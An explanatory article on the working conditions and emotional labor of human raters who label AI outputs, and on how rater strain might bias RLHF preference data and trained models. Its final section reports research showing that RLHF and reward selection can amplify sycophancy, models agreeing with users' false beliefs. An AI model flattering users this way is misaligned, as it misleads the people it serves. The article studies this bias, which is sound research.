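# Emotional labor and wellbeing of human raters, and their effect on the quality of AI feedback

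## Who rates AI outputs and what their labels are used for

AI developers pay human raters to compare, score or label AI outputs and training data. Developers use the results to guide a model's training and to evaluate it afterwards. Some raters pick the better of two chatbot answers, others classify descriptions of abuse, and a growing number are lawyers, doctors and writers who specify what a good answer in their field contains. Many work on short contracts while software records their activity. Some of the work involves emotional labor, which means managing one's feelings, or how one shows them, as part of the job.

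Researchers and journalists have documented harm to people in these jobs and related ones. Very few studies have directly measured whether this harm also makes labels less accurate or less honest. The question matters outside the workplace because a model trained on the labels tends to reproduce whatever patterns they contain, including any that come from the raters' circumstances rather than the outputs.

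### From a rater's screen to a trained model

The simplest label raters produce is the preference label, which records which of two model outputs a rater judged better. A typical rating screen, used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users, showed a query with two responses side by side and offered five choices, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no neutral option, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Like other developers, Anthropic then reduced each rating to a choice of A or B before training, so confident and hesitant labels counted equally.

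Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote ideal answers to sample prompts, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise preference labels.

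OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score predicting how highly people would rate it. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point gap means about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. In the final stage, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the contractors' judgments shaped the model through scores on answers they had never read. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version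 of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The other tasks

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labeling (identifying or categorizing an item), evaluation (judging it by preference or against a rubric of written scoring criteria) and production (making new data). Safety labeling is a form of categorization, in which the InstructGPT contractors marked whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, or encouraged violence or self-harm. Production includes the ideal answers these contractors wrote and red teaming, in which workers write prompts meant to draw undesirable outputs from a model.

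Raters continue to evaluate AI products after their public release. Nieman Lab reported in 2025 that one rater on Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, reads real, anonymized conversations with commercial chatbots and scores the replies against a rubric. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this work to editing, since the rater judges whether a text is clear and accurate.

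OpenAI also used contractors to evaluate InstructGPT. It checked the result with a second group who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred the new models at about the same rate as the first group. But both groups came from the same vendors, so a bias common to that workforce could have gone undetected.

### Laboratories, vendors and workers

A lab usually buys labels from a vendor. The two agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases, and the vendor recruits and supervises the workers. According to Lambert, a typical contract for preference data lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early batches are for calibration, and labs have to book workers with scarce skills, such as mathematics, weeks ahead.

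The workforce behind a dataset can be small. Ten contractors from the freelance marketplace Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI produced the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. Each comparison took them about ten minutes. Five people produced around half of the dataset, averaging a tenth each, so one person's bad month could noticeably affect the data.

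Raters vary in how much contact they have with the laboratories that use their labels. The InstructGPT contractors could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. Mercor is a company that now supplies professionals to AI laboratories. Its managers called the laboratory only "the client", and one contractor had to install monitoring software, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in The Verge. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) adds that heavy non-disclosure agreements cover the work. Raters working under these conditions have little chance to ask what their labels are for.

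The kind of worker has changed as well. According to an article from Rutgers University, the leading laboratories have largely stopped using simple labeling, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs, and now buy complex demonstrations of professional work. 凤凰网 reports that they changed because chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics to serve as tests. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive compares a poet's rubric for model-written poems with an English professor's rubric for student essays.

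A careless rubric criterion affects every answer that a developer grades against the rubric, while a careless preference label spoils only one comparison. The wellbeing of people who write rubrics is therefore more important, if anything, than that of raters who label preferences.

Pay varies widely. The Outlier rater whom Nieman Lab interviewed earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings that ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for attorneys. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). High rates have not made the work secure, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the most elite of these workers as expendable.

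### What AI feedback has replaced

AI models now do much of the routine comparison of outputs. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and he notes that many teams new to RLHF use no human data. The leading laboratories have not published their mix of human and AI labels. AI models also do much of the grading against rubrics after professionals write them.

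In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report that language models match people on narrow, structured labeling tasks but can fail on subjective or ambiguous ones. The models also show some human weaknesses, such as preferring the first option on a list. People therefore still write expert criteria, judge contested cases and check AI-suggested labels, although Eckman and colleagues warn that seeing a suggested label can lead checkers to defer to it. Harvey and colleagues point out that when the aim is to find out what people prefer, an AI label is the wrong kind of evidence, regardless of its content.

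Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. Human data is low in bias only if raters' errors point in different directions, and working conditions are one reason they might point the same way.

### What makes a label good

Label quality has three parts. A label is accurate if it captures what the task is meant to measure, consistent if the same rater would give the same label again later, and honest if it reflects the rater's own judgment under the instructions rather than a guess at what a checker will accept.

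Raters can be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated a set of comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where their original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is tiny, but few researchers test whether raters repeat their choices. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a test.

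Honesty is harder to observe, partly because the usual checks reward raters for agreeing with someone else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that Scale AI mixed items on which its trusted labelers had already agreed into freelancers' work and kept a running estimate of each person's reliability. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT, it counted against them any rate of agreement with its researchers below 75%. Such checks catch careless work, but they also give a rater who honestly prefers a blunt answer some reason to mark the polite one, if polite answers usually pass.

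Most teams judge quality by agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, but this can mislead. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers to medical questions, and one answer in each pair contains a factual error. In six pairs the correct answer reads more smoothly, and in the other four the faulty one does. Two hurried raters always choose the smoother answer, so they agree on all ten pairs but are right on only six. Two slower raters check the facts, and each gets two pairs wrong, with no overlap. They agree on only six pairs, but each is right on eight.

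Raters who give preference labels often agree with each other a little over 70% of the time. OpenAI's raters agreed on 72% to 73% of two-way choices in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), *WebGPT*, and the InstructGPT work, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. These figures don't measure how often the raters agreed on the wrong choice.

The distinction that matters here is between random error and shared bias. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a true value plus an error, and split the error into three terms:

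error = β + ρ + σ

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the rater's lasting tendency, due for example to expertise or ideology, and σ is the effect of temporary states such as fatigue, distraction or hunger. Their example of σ is an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on the next.

Pooling labels from several raters removes most of their independent errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Pooling doesn't remove an error that every rater makes, so a thousand hurried raters in the medical example would still be right on six pairs out of ten. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority label of three raters raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. Fully independent errors would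 have raised it to about 81%. Some comparisons were probably hard for everyone, which would explain part of the shortfall, and the raters' shared habits may explain more.

A rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and emotional control while labeling, belongs in σ. Across a large group, the effects of one rater's bad night and another's noisy room will roughly cancel out. But a punishing quota or a week of violent material could shift a whole team's labels in the same direction, perhaps towards whichever choice is quicker. This would be rater state bias, a consistent shift in labels caused by the raters' state rather than the outputs they compare.

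Pooling ratings does not always cancel out raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to people often answering without settled opinions, which may have nothing to do with wellbeing. The study therefore does not show that distress makes pooling fail.

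### Content moderators as a comparison

Much of the evidence on harm comes from content moderators, people paid to decide whether material posted online breaks a platform's rules. The moderation and AI labeling workforces overlap. Time magazine reported in 2022 and 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had workers in Nairobi moderating Facebook posts and labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. AI labelers can also see much the same material as moderators. *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. Both groups apply written rules under supervisors who score their decisions.

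The comparison with content moderators gets weaker as raters see less harmful content. A moderator may see harmful posts all day, whereas sexual and violent content was so rare in InstructGPT's data that OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between its models on those measures. A lawyer who writes rubrics may never see any. Pay and control also differ. A member of the Stanford project earned $100 an hour writing reasoning questions for OpenAI, and had read about contractors elsewhere who received $1 or $2. Stanford HAI suggests that red teaming may give workers more agency than moderation, though red teamers have to write the harmful requests as well as read the replies.

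An auditor can check a content moderator's decision against platform policy, but there is often no comparable standard for checking a rater's preference between two acceptable answers. Findings on moderators' trauma symptoms apply most directly to raters who handle graphic material for low pay, and even for those raters, symptom scores don't measure the quality of their labels.

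## What emotional labor theory predicts for raters

Researchers were studying how managing one's feelings wears workers down long before people began rating chatbot answers. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild started with flight attendants. At a Delta Airlines training center in the early 1980s, she heard a pilot tell recruits to "smile like you really mean it", and she knew from her interviews how much anxiety, boredom and resentment the smile could hide. In *The Managed Heart*, Hochschild (1983) called the effort of closing the gap between feeling and display emotional labor, which she defined as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. She called the same effort emotion work when it is unpaid, as at a family party. Popular usage has since blurred the two, as The Conversation's *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong*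 points out.

Hochschild also thought that people learn from their feelings how a situation compares with what they expected and what they are ready to do about it. She argued that managing feelings for a wage impairs this "signal function". A flight attendant can do her job well without consulting her irritation, but a rater may need that kind of reaction to decide whether a chatbot's reply is cruel.

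### Surface acting and deep acting

Display rules are a job's stated or implied rules about which emotions to show and which to hide. In *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads*, a review of three decades of research, Grandey and Gabriel (2015) note that most service jobs call for positive displays, while bill collectors may have to look stern and judges neutral. Neutral rules are the closest to those of content moderation, and they may be hard to follow. In an experiment by Trougakos and colleagues that the review describes, people conducting polls on a campus were told to appear either positive or neutral, and those told to appear neutral suppressed their feelings more. Workers who appear neutral also get little warmth from other people in return for their effort.

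Workers who don't feel what the rule requires can fake it, which is surface acting, or try to feel it, which is deep acting. A nurse with an insolent patient can hide her irritation behind a kind expression, or she can remind herself of what the patient is going through until she feels some sympathy. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and Wax (2012) explain in *Moving emotional labor beyond surface and deep acting* that workers who fake have to keep hiding the real feeling for as long as it lasts, whereas workers who change the feeling make most of the effort at the start.

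Surface acting is quicker than deep acting, though. In a call-center simulation that Grandey and Gabriel describe, participants listened to a recording of a difficult call they had just handled and continuously rated what they had felt and how much they had been acting. When the caller was rude, surface acting rose sharply, while deep acting rose more slowly. A moderator with a few seconds per item may have time only for surface acting.

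### From acting to exhaustion

There are two main explanations of why faking emotions, or surface acting, should harm workers. Hochschild argued that acting against one's feelings creates tension and, over the years, estranges workers from themselves. Later researchers have mostly held that controlling emotions uses up a limited supply of energy, which support from colleagues or a customer's thanks can partly restore. Surface acting keeps using this energy but restores little of it, because people respond less warmly to a display that seems false.

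The theory predicts that workers who lose more energy than they regain will burn out. The central part of burnout is emotional exhaustion. Burnt-out workers also become detached and start to treat people as objects, which psychologists call depersonalization, and they begin to feel that their work achieves little. To protect their remaining energy, they withdraw by arriving late, taking long breaks, putting in less effort or quitting.

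*The impact of emotional labor on turnover intention* (An, Yin and Wang, 2026) tested part of this sequence in a survey of 265 frontline employees at a Chinese bank. Those who did more surface acting were more inclined to leave, and burnout statistically accounted for about 53% of that link. The link between surface acting and burnout was weaker among employees who felt supported by the bank. The survey can't establish the order of events, because people who have already decided to leave may fake their emotions more and feel more burnt out as a result.

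Working conditions seem to affect how much acting harms workers. Grandey and Gabriel cite studies in which surface acting caused less strain in jobs with more autonomy and less dissatisfaction where employers paid a bonus for it. If this carries over to raters, emotional labor poses a greater risk to closely monitored workers on low pay than to lawyers who earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

### What the meta-analyses found

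Hülsheger and Schewe (2011), in *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor*, pooled 494 correlations from 95 independent studies of surface acting, deep acting and emotion-rule dissonance, a mismatch between what workers feel and what the job requires them to show. Surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance correlated .39 to .48 with impaired wellbeing and −.24 to −.40 with job attitudes such as satisfaction. Their correlations with performance were much smaller, between −.05 and −.20. Deep acting was only weakly linked to impaired wellbeing. It correlated .18 with emotional performance, meaning success in showing the required emotions, and .37 with customer satisfaction.

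Suppose a worker does more surface acting than about 84% of colleagues. If scores follow a bell curve, these correlations imply that the worker's expected wellbeing is clearly worse than average, at the 65th to 68th percentile for impairment. Expected performance is slightly below average, at the 42nd to 48th percentile.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues reached similar results from 109 studies of more than 36,000 people, probably including many of the same studies. Surface acting correlated .40 with burnout, and deep acting hardly at all. They found no reliable link between surface acting and performance. Withdrawal from work correlated .12 with surface acting across only two studies, and .41 with emotional dissonance, the gap between felt and displayed emotion, across only four. Withdrawal is the step in the theory that matters most for label quality, but it has some of the thinnest evidence.

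More recent work has broadly similar findings on wellbeing. Humphrey (2023), in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, combined 545 correlations from 175 studies and found that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees, depending on whether they use surface or deep acting. According to Sather (2026), in *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a 2025 meta-analysis of many occupations by Zhao, Gao and Gao linked surface acting and emotional dissonance to depression, anxiety and insomnia, but found no consistent link for deep acting.

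Humphrey also found that the effects differed in size between collectivist and individualist cultures. This matters for a rating workforce spread over many countries, but researchers disagree about which cultures have the stronger effects. Grandey and Gabriel cite evidence that surface acting is less distressing where people value social harmony. An and colleagues suggest that it may be more draining in Chinese banks, where staff feel strong pressure to hide frustration even with unreasonable customers.

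### What service jobs cannot show about rating

None of these meta-analyses was designed to study AI raters. Most of their evidence is about harm to workers, and none is about label quality.

The correlations also don't establish what causes what. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that surface acting correlated .31 with neuroticism and .36 with a general tendency to negative moods. Unhappy people may fake more and also report more burnout, whatever their job demands. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grandey and Gabriel report that surface acting is still linked to strain when researchers control for negative traits, and when they measure surface acting before strain. Grandey and Gabriel are more critical of the questionnaires, because some items meant to measure surface acting also measure bad mood or stress, which would inflate the correlation with poor wellbeing.

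Sciotto and Pace (2022), in *The Role of Surface Acting in the Relationship between Job Stressors*, observe that earlier research on emotional dissonance had mostly studied service workers. One common questionnaire item, "I fake a good mood when interacting with customers", doesn't apply to a rater comparing two essays alone. Performance is also measured differently, since in a service job it may be a supervisor's rating or a customer's impression, neither of which resembles the accuracy of a label.

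Deep acting may not be as harmless for raters as it is for service workers, whose customers reward them for seeming sincere. An and colleagues describe a study of Korean office workers in which deep acting was associated with more burnout. The study's researchers attributed this to the workers not dealing with customers, and most raters don't deal with customers either.

### Trauma, fatigue and moral distress

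Raters can suffer at work even when their job requires no acting. Secondary traumatic stress consists of trauma symptoms, such as intrusive images, caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Mental fatigue is the decline in attention and effort that follows long periods of demanding thought, even about something pleasant. Moral distress arises when people believe they know the right thing to do but their job prevents them from doing it. Emotional labor theory doesn't explain any of these. Sather notes that the theory attributes harm to depleted self-control, not to overexposure.

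Suppose a content moderator reviews violent videos against a quota, in an office where supervisors disapprove of visible upset. If the employer lets staff swear, cry or leave the room, she has less to hide, but she may still think about the videos at night. Blurring the videos would reduce her exposure, yet she would still be tired in the seventh hour of a shift. A break would help with the tiredness but not with her belief that the rules make her leave up a post that puts someone in danger. She needs different rules or the authority to make exceptions to address that.

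These problems should also affect labels in different ways. Fatigue should build up over a shift and ease after a break, while trauma should mostly affect labels on material similar to what caused it. A morally distressed moderator might break the policy on purpose, or follow it and record decisions she thinks are wrong. The effects of emotional labor should increase with how much she has to hide. In practice the problems will often occur together, because a worker only has to hide distress if she feels it. A researcher who finds worse labels in a distressed team therefore can't assume that emotional labor is the cause.

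### An essay rater, a moderator and a chat operator

A rater who compares two essays at home and picks the better one isn't doing emotional labor by Hochschild's definition, even if she is bored or tired. Nobody sees her face, and her instructions are about the essays, so she has no display rule to obey. Much preference labeling is like this. If she later writes a cheerful message to a manager who wrongly rejected her work, that message is emotional labor.

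The moderator who hides disgust to keep pace is a harder case. If he works in an office where a supervisor expects composure, he has an audience and a neutral display rule. In a later preface to her book, Hochschild describes judges in a similar position, who have to manage their horror at evidence of murder and child rape while appearing impartial. If the moderator works alone, the only monitoring may be software that records his speed. He still has to suppress his disgust because it slows him down, but he has no audience to hide it from. Psychologists call this emotion regulation, a broader term for any attempt to influence one's own emotions.

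A Kenyan worker has described in detail a job that involved feigning affection in chat conversations. This is emotional labor by almost any definition, because the operator's pay depends on convincing someone else of a feeling the operator may not have. The operator expresses the feeling in text instead of through facial expressions, but Grandey and Gabriel already count email and chat with customers as part of the field. An operator can type endearments while feeling nothing, or imagine the relationship vividly enough to feel some warmth.

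Sather describes a related practice among sex workers, who create a work persona with its own name and life story to separate the job from their private selves. Nobody has established whether such personas protect or harm people in the long run. If a developer trains a model on an operator's messages, the operator is producing data rather than rating it, and the model learns from affection the operator was paid to simulate.

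### How widely to use the term

Only some rating is emotional labor in the strict sense, but there is a good case for using the term more widely, because hiding one's feelings seems to go with poor mental health in many settings. *Emotional Demand and Mental Health in Korean Employees* links having to hide feelings at work to psychological distress, more strongly where the demand was more severe. In *The Complexity of Deep Acting*, Singh, Repchuck and Mohaghan studied 854 mental health and library workers in Ontario. Those who did more surface acting had worse mental health, and the study found no significant evidence that the association depended on whether the job required them to show positive emotions or hide negative ones.

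Research on emotional labor also covers interactions with people other than customers. In 41% of the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled, the interactions were with coworkers, managers or others inside the organization. Suppressing disgust is probably tiring even when nobody is watching.

Grandey and Gabriel give the main argument against a broad definition of emotional labor. If it includes every effort to control feelings at work, they ask, how does it differ from emotion regulation? The audience also matters in the theory, because its gratitude can restore a worker's energy, and a worker who fakes a smile may not receive any. A broad definition could also lead a company to teach its moderators to manage their feelings when it should show them fewer violent videos.

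On balance, it is reasonable to use "emotional labor" in the wider sense to describe raters' work, because a job can require people to control their feelings even when nobody sees the result. But the correlations of .39 to .48 come mostly from jobs in which workers dealt with other people, so they can't be used to estimate the harm to a rater who works alone.

### What should happen to the labels

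If the theory applies to raters, burnt-out raters should put in less effort. They might read only the opening of each answer, skip fact-checking, and pick whichever answer is longer or reads more smoothly. They might also choose "about the same" more often when that option is available. Their labels would be less accurate, and combining labels from several raters wouldn't help if they all took the same shortcut.

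Judgments of harm could change even if effort doesn't. Raters who have become detached, or who no longer notice the signals that Hochschild described, may score a threatening reply as milder than they would have in their first week. Surface acting leaves disgust in place, so a rater can still draw on it when deciding how bad something is, but deep acting changes the feeling itself. A moderator who has taught himself to see a corpse as a pattern of pixels may be less exhausted than his colleagues, but his labels may have shifted more than theirs. A wellbeing survey would show nothing wrong with him. A company that taught this technique to a whole team could introduce rater state bias.

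His new labels wouldn't necessarily be worse, since a shocked moderator may overrate harm. To find out, a researcher would need a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' feelings, such as a written policy with examples that experts have scored.

A more speculative prediction is that raters will give compliant answers. Workers who are used to showing the feelings an employer wants may start giving the labels they think it wants. This would amount to surface acting, with the label as the display. It would make labels less honest and might also increase agreement between raters. Research on service work offers little help in testing this idea, because it scores emotional performance by how well an employee's display matches what the job requires. Deep acting correlates positively with that score, but this is not evidence that it makes people more honest.

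Hülsheger and Schewe found only small correlations with performance, which is a reason not to assume that any of these effects is large. Grandey and Gabriel do report experiments that simulated service work, in which managing emotions led to worse results on later tests of attention and decision making, apparently because of surface acting and not deep acting. Researchers explained this by ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. Several large replication attempts have since found little or no ego depletion in standard laboratory tasks, so the service-work results call for caution. Even supporters of the idea expected motivation and rest breaks to offset much of the loss.

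The correlations could also understate the problem, because they measure differences between workers. If a moderation job numbed everyone on a team equally, the whole team's labels could shift without producing any correlation between surface acting and performance. Detecting that shift would require comparing different teams, or comparing the same raters' labels before and after they began the work.

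Effects of the size found in service jobs would be hard to detect in a typical group of raters. A study that compares raters with one another would need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −.20, and more than 3,000 for one of −.05. InstructGPT used only about 40 contractors.

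## How changed judgments and dishonest reports could reach a trained model

Strain could change a rater's label in two ways. Suppose a rater would normally prefer chatbot answer A to answer B. After a month of reading distressing conversations, she may sincerely prefer B and mark it. Or she may still think A is better but mark B because she expects a checker to accept B and can't risk a rejection. Both cases put the same label in the dataset, but only the second is dishonest.

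Changed judgments and dishonest reports need different remedies. Time away from distressing material might restore a rater's earlier judgment, but it wouldn't help someone who misreports because she fears losing her contract. Dropping the penalty for mismatches would ease that fear without reversing a changed judgment. A developer could try to tell the two problems apart by asking raters to repeat some comparisons and promising that nobody will score their answers. If the raters believe the promise, those who were misreporting should return to honest labels at once, while those whose judgment has changed should keep giving the same labels.

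### How changed judgments shift the average

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, follow changed judgments through each stage of RLHF. They start with p₀, the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a particular answer. Strain changes that probability by δ, and a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters. The average preference in the data is then:

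(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

Suppose there are 1,000 labels on pairs where unstrained raters would split evenly, so p₀ = 0.50, with f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15. The 800 labels from unstrained raters divide 400 to 400, and the 200 from strained raters divide 130 to 70. The total is 530 to 470, so the probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53.

The size and sign of δ can vary with the prompt. It may be close to zero for a question about tax law and large for a message from someone who is grieving. It is negative when strain makes raters judge the answer less favorably.

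This calculation does not assume that the strained raters share a workplace. Even if each were strained for private reasons, the three-point shift would remain after pooling as long as strain tends to push judgments in the same direction.

### From three points to a model's answers

If the reward model fits the labels exactly, the gap between its scores for two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The shift therefore changes the gap by:

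Δr = ln[(p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

With the numbers above, Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(1), or about 0.12, so two answers that should have received equal rewards now differ slightly.

The last stage of training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers but also penalizes it, with strength λ, for moving far from its starting behavior. For an ideally trained model, the shift multiplies the odds of the favored answer over the other one by e^(Δr/λ). This factor is only 1.13 at λ = 1 but about 3.3 at λ = 0.1, which means a model that would have given the two answers equally often now gives the favored one 77% of the time.

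The result depends heavily on the inputs. With f = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider, the average moves by one point and the factor at λ = 0.1 is about 1.5. The result also depends on how close the answers were to begin with. If raters prefer an answer by four to one, its lead in reward is about 1.39, which at λ = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about a million. Taking 0.12 off that lead would make no visible difference. Rater state bias should therefore show mainly where raters are nearly indifferent, for example between two acceptable ways of comforting someone.

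These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured f or δ in RLHF data, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no data from raters. They base their premise that annotation work can cause lasting strain mostly on studies and reporting about content moderators and safety labelers. They suggest this strain could reach preference labels if workers rotate between safety labeling and preference ranking, or if the preference tasks themselves contain prompts about abuse and self-harm. Public sources don't show how often either happens. A real training run also stops short of the mathematical ideal, and later stages of training may dilute the effect.

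If the bias exists, developers could miss it when they test a reward model on preferences held back from training, because those preferences may come from the same strained workforce.

### What correlation between raters changes

In this model, the expected shift is fδ whether or not raters are strained together. Correlation between their errors doesn't make the bias larger, but it reduces how much information the sample provides.

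Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in a cluster, such as one vendor's office, and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. ρ is 0 if raters in a cluster are no more alike than raters from different clusters, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters that would give the same precision. If 1,000 raters each give one label, in clusters of 200 with ρ = 0.1, D is 20.9 and they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. At ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to about 25. These correlations are illustrative too, since nobody has measured ρ among RLHF raters.

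Clustering makes the bias harder to detect. With 1,000 independent raters, an average near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a shift of three points is just large enough to notice. With 48 independent raters, the standard error is about 7 points, which is too large for that shift to be noticeable. A developer who ignored the clusters could also mistake one office's unusual week for a trend across the workforce. Because a single dataset may come from only a few teams, its actual bias could be well above or below the expected three points.

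### What strained raters might prefer

The algebra works for any shift in judgment, so a testable hypothesis has to specify which answers strained raters would favor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that they favor answers that acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror them, and stay with them for a long time before suggesting anything practical. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". Their reasoning draws on research suggesting that people treat their own mood as information about whatever they are judging, and on attachment theory, in which distressed people seek closeness and safety. They make five predictions:

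1. Raters increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as their total exposure to distressing content grows.
2. The pattern in a model's answers is strongest on prompts about trauma, loneliness and attachment, and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on prompts related to trauma and become similar on neutral ones.
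4. On distress prompts, affected models do more validating for each suggestion of help or a next step.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support and less often give a formulaic refusal.

Only the first of these is about raters, and outsiders can't test it because companies hold the records. The others concern models, whose behavior has many possible causes. A company may have made its product emotionally engaging on purpose. A voice feature may make a model seem warmer, or users may imagine warmth that isn't there. Hidden instructions or later training may also change how a model responds to distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept all of these as rival explanations, though any of them could occur together with rater strain.

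They compare their hypothesis with a simple alternative, in which a developer has trained for a friendly tone and warmth rises by about the same amount on every kind of prompt. That alternative is easy to rule out, but a developer who told well-rested raters to reward extra gentleness towards grieving users would also produce the second predicted result.

The proposed direction of the shift is also questionable. Burnout research describes exhausted workers as detached, and a detached rater might prefer a brisk answer to a warm one. If some raters became needier and others more detached, δ would be positive for one group and negative for the other, and much of the effect could cancel out.

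The planned pilot study would not settle this. It would compare three successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, by collecting five answers to each of 200 prompts from each stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages, so the pilot would test the measures of emotional style, not the effect of strain on people. It could still show whether a model used as a judge passes its style on to the model trained on its ratings. AI models now do much of the routine comparison, so a bias that began with human raters might spread this way without further human labels.

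The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions. It would also be weaker if individual raters showed no drift within a session, or if a simple correction for how the work was organized removed any drift. Studies of annotation records have begun to look for such drift. Stable labels would be weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a team under constant strain could be consistently biased, and only a comparison with less strained raters would reveal that. Experiments on mood and judgment come closer to such a comparison.

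### Flattery as a better-studied case

Researchers have more evidence about a different bias in preference labels. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove under what conditions training on human preferences will increase it.

They take a prompt in which the user states a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. To connect this with raters, they look only at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

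B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

P is the proportion of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward whenever B is positive.

B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose there are ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correcting answer. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction by 55% to 45%, but only 10% prefer the tenth, which is grossly wrong. Most raters therefore favor agreement in nine of the ten comparisons, yet B is about −0.04, and light training would make agreement slightly rarer. Heavier training, such as at λ = 0.1, would make agreement more common, because the highest-scoring answers dominate and those are the nine that narrowly beat the correction. Similarly, if strain shifts labels slightly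 on average, that average doesn't determine how a model will change.

The amount of change also depends on how the model behaved before this training. If it almost never agreed with false beliefs, training has few such answers to reinforce. Raters' preference for unconditional comfort should therefore have the most influence on a model that already offers it fairly often.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. This is good evidence that selecting for reward can magnify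 a bias in the reward model. The experiment doesn't show where the bias came from, since it didn't study the people who labeled the data.

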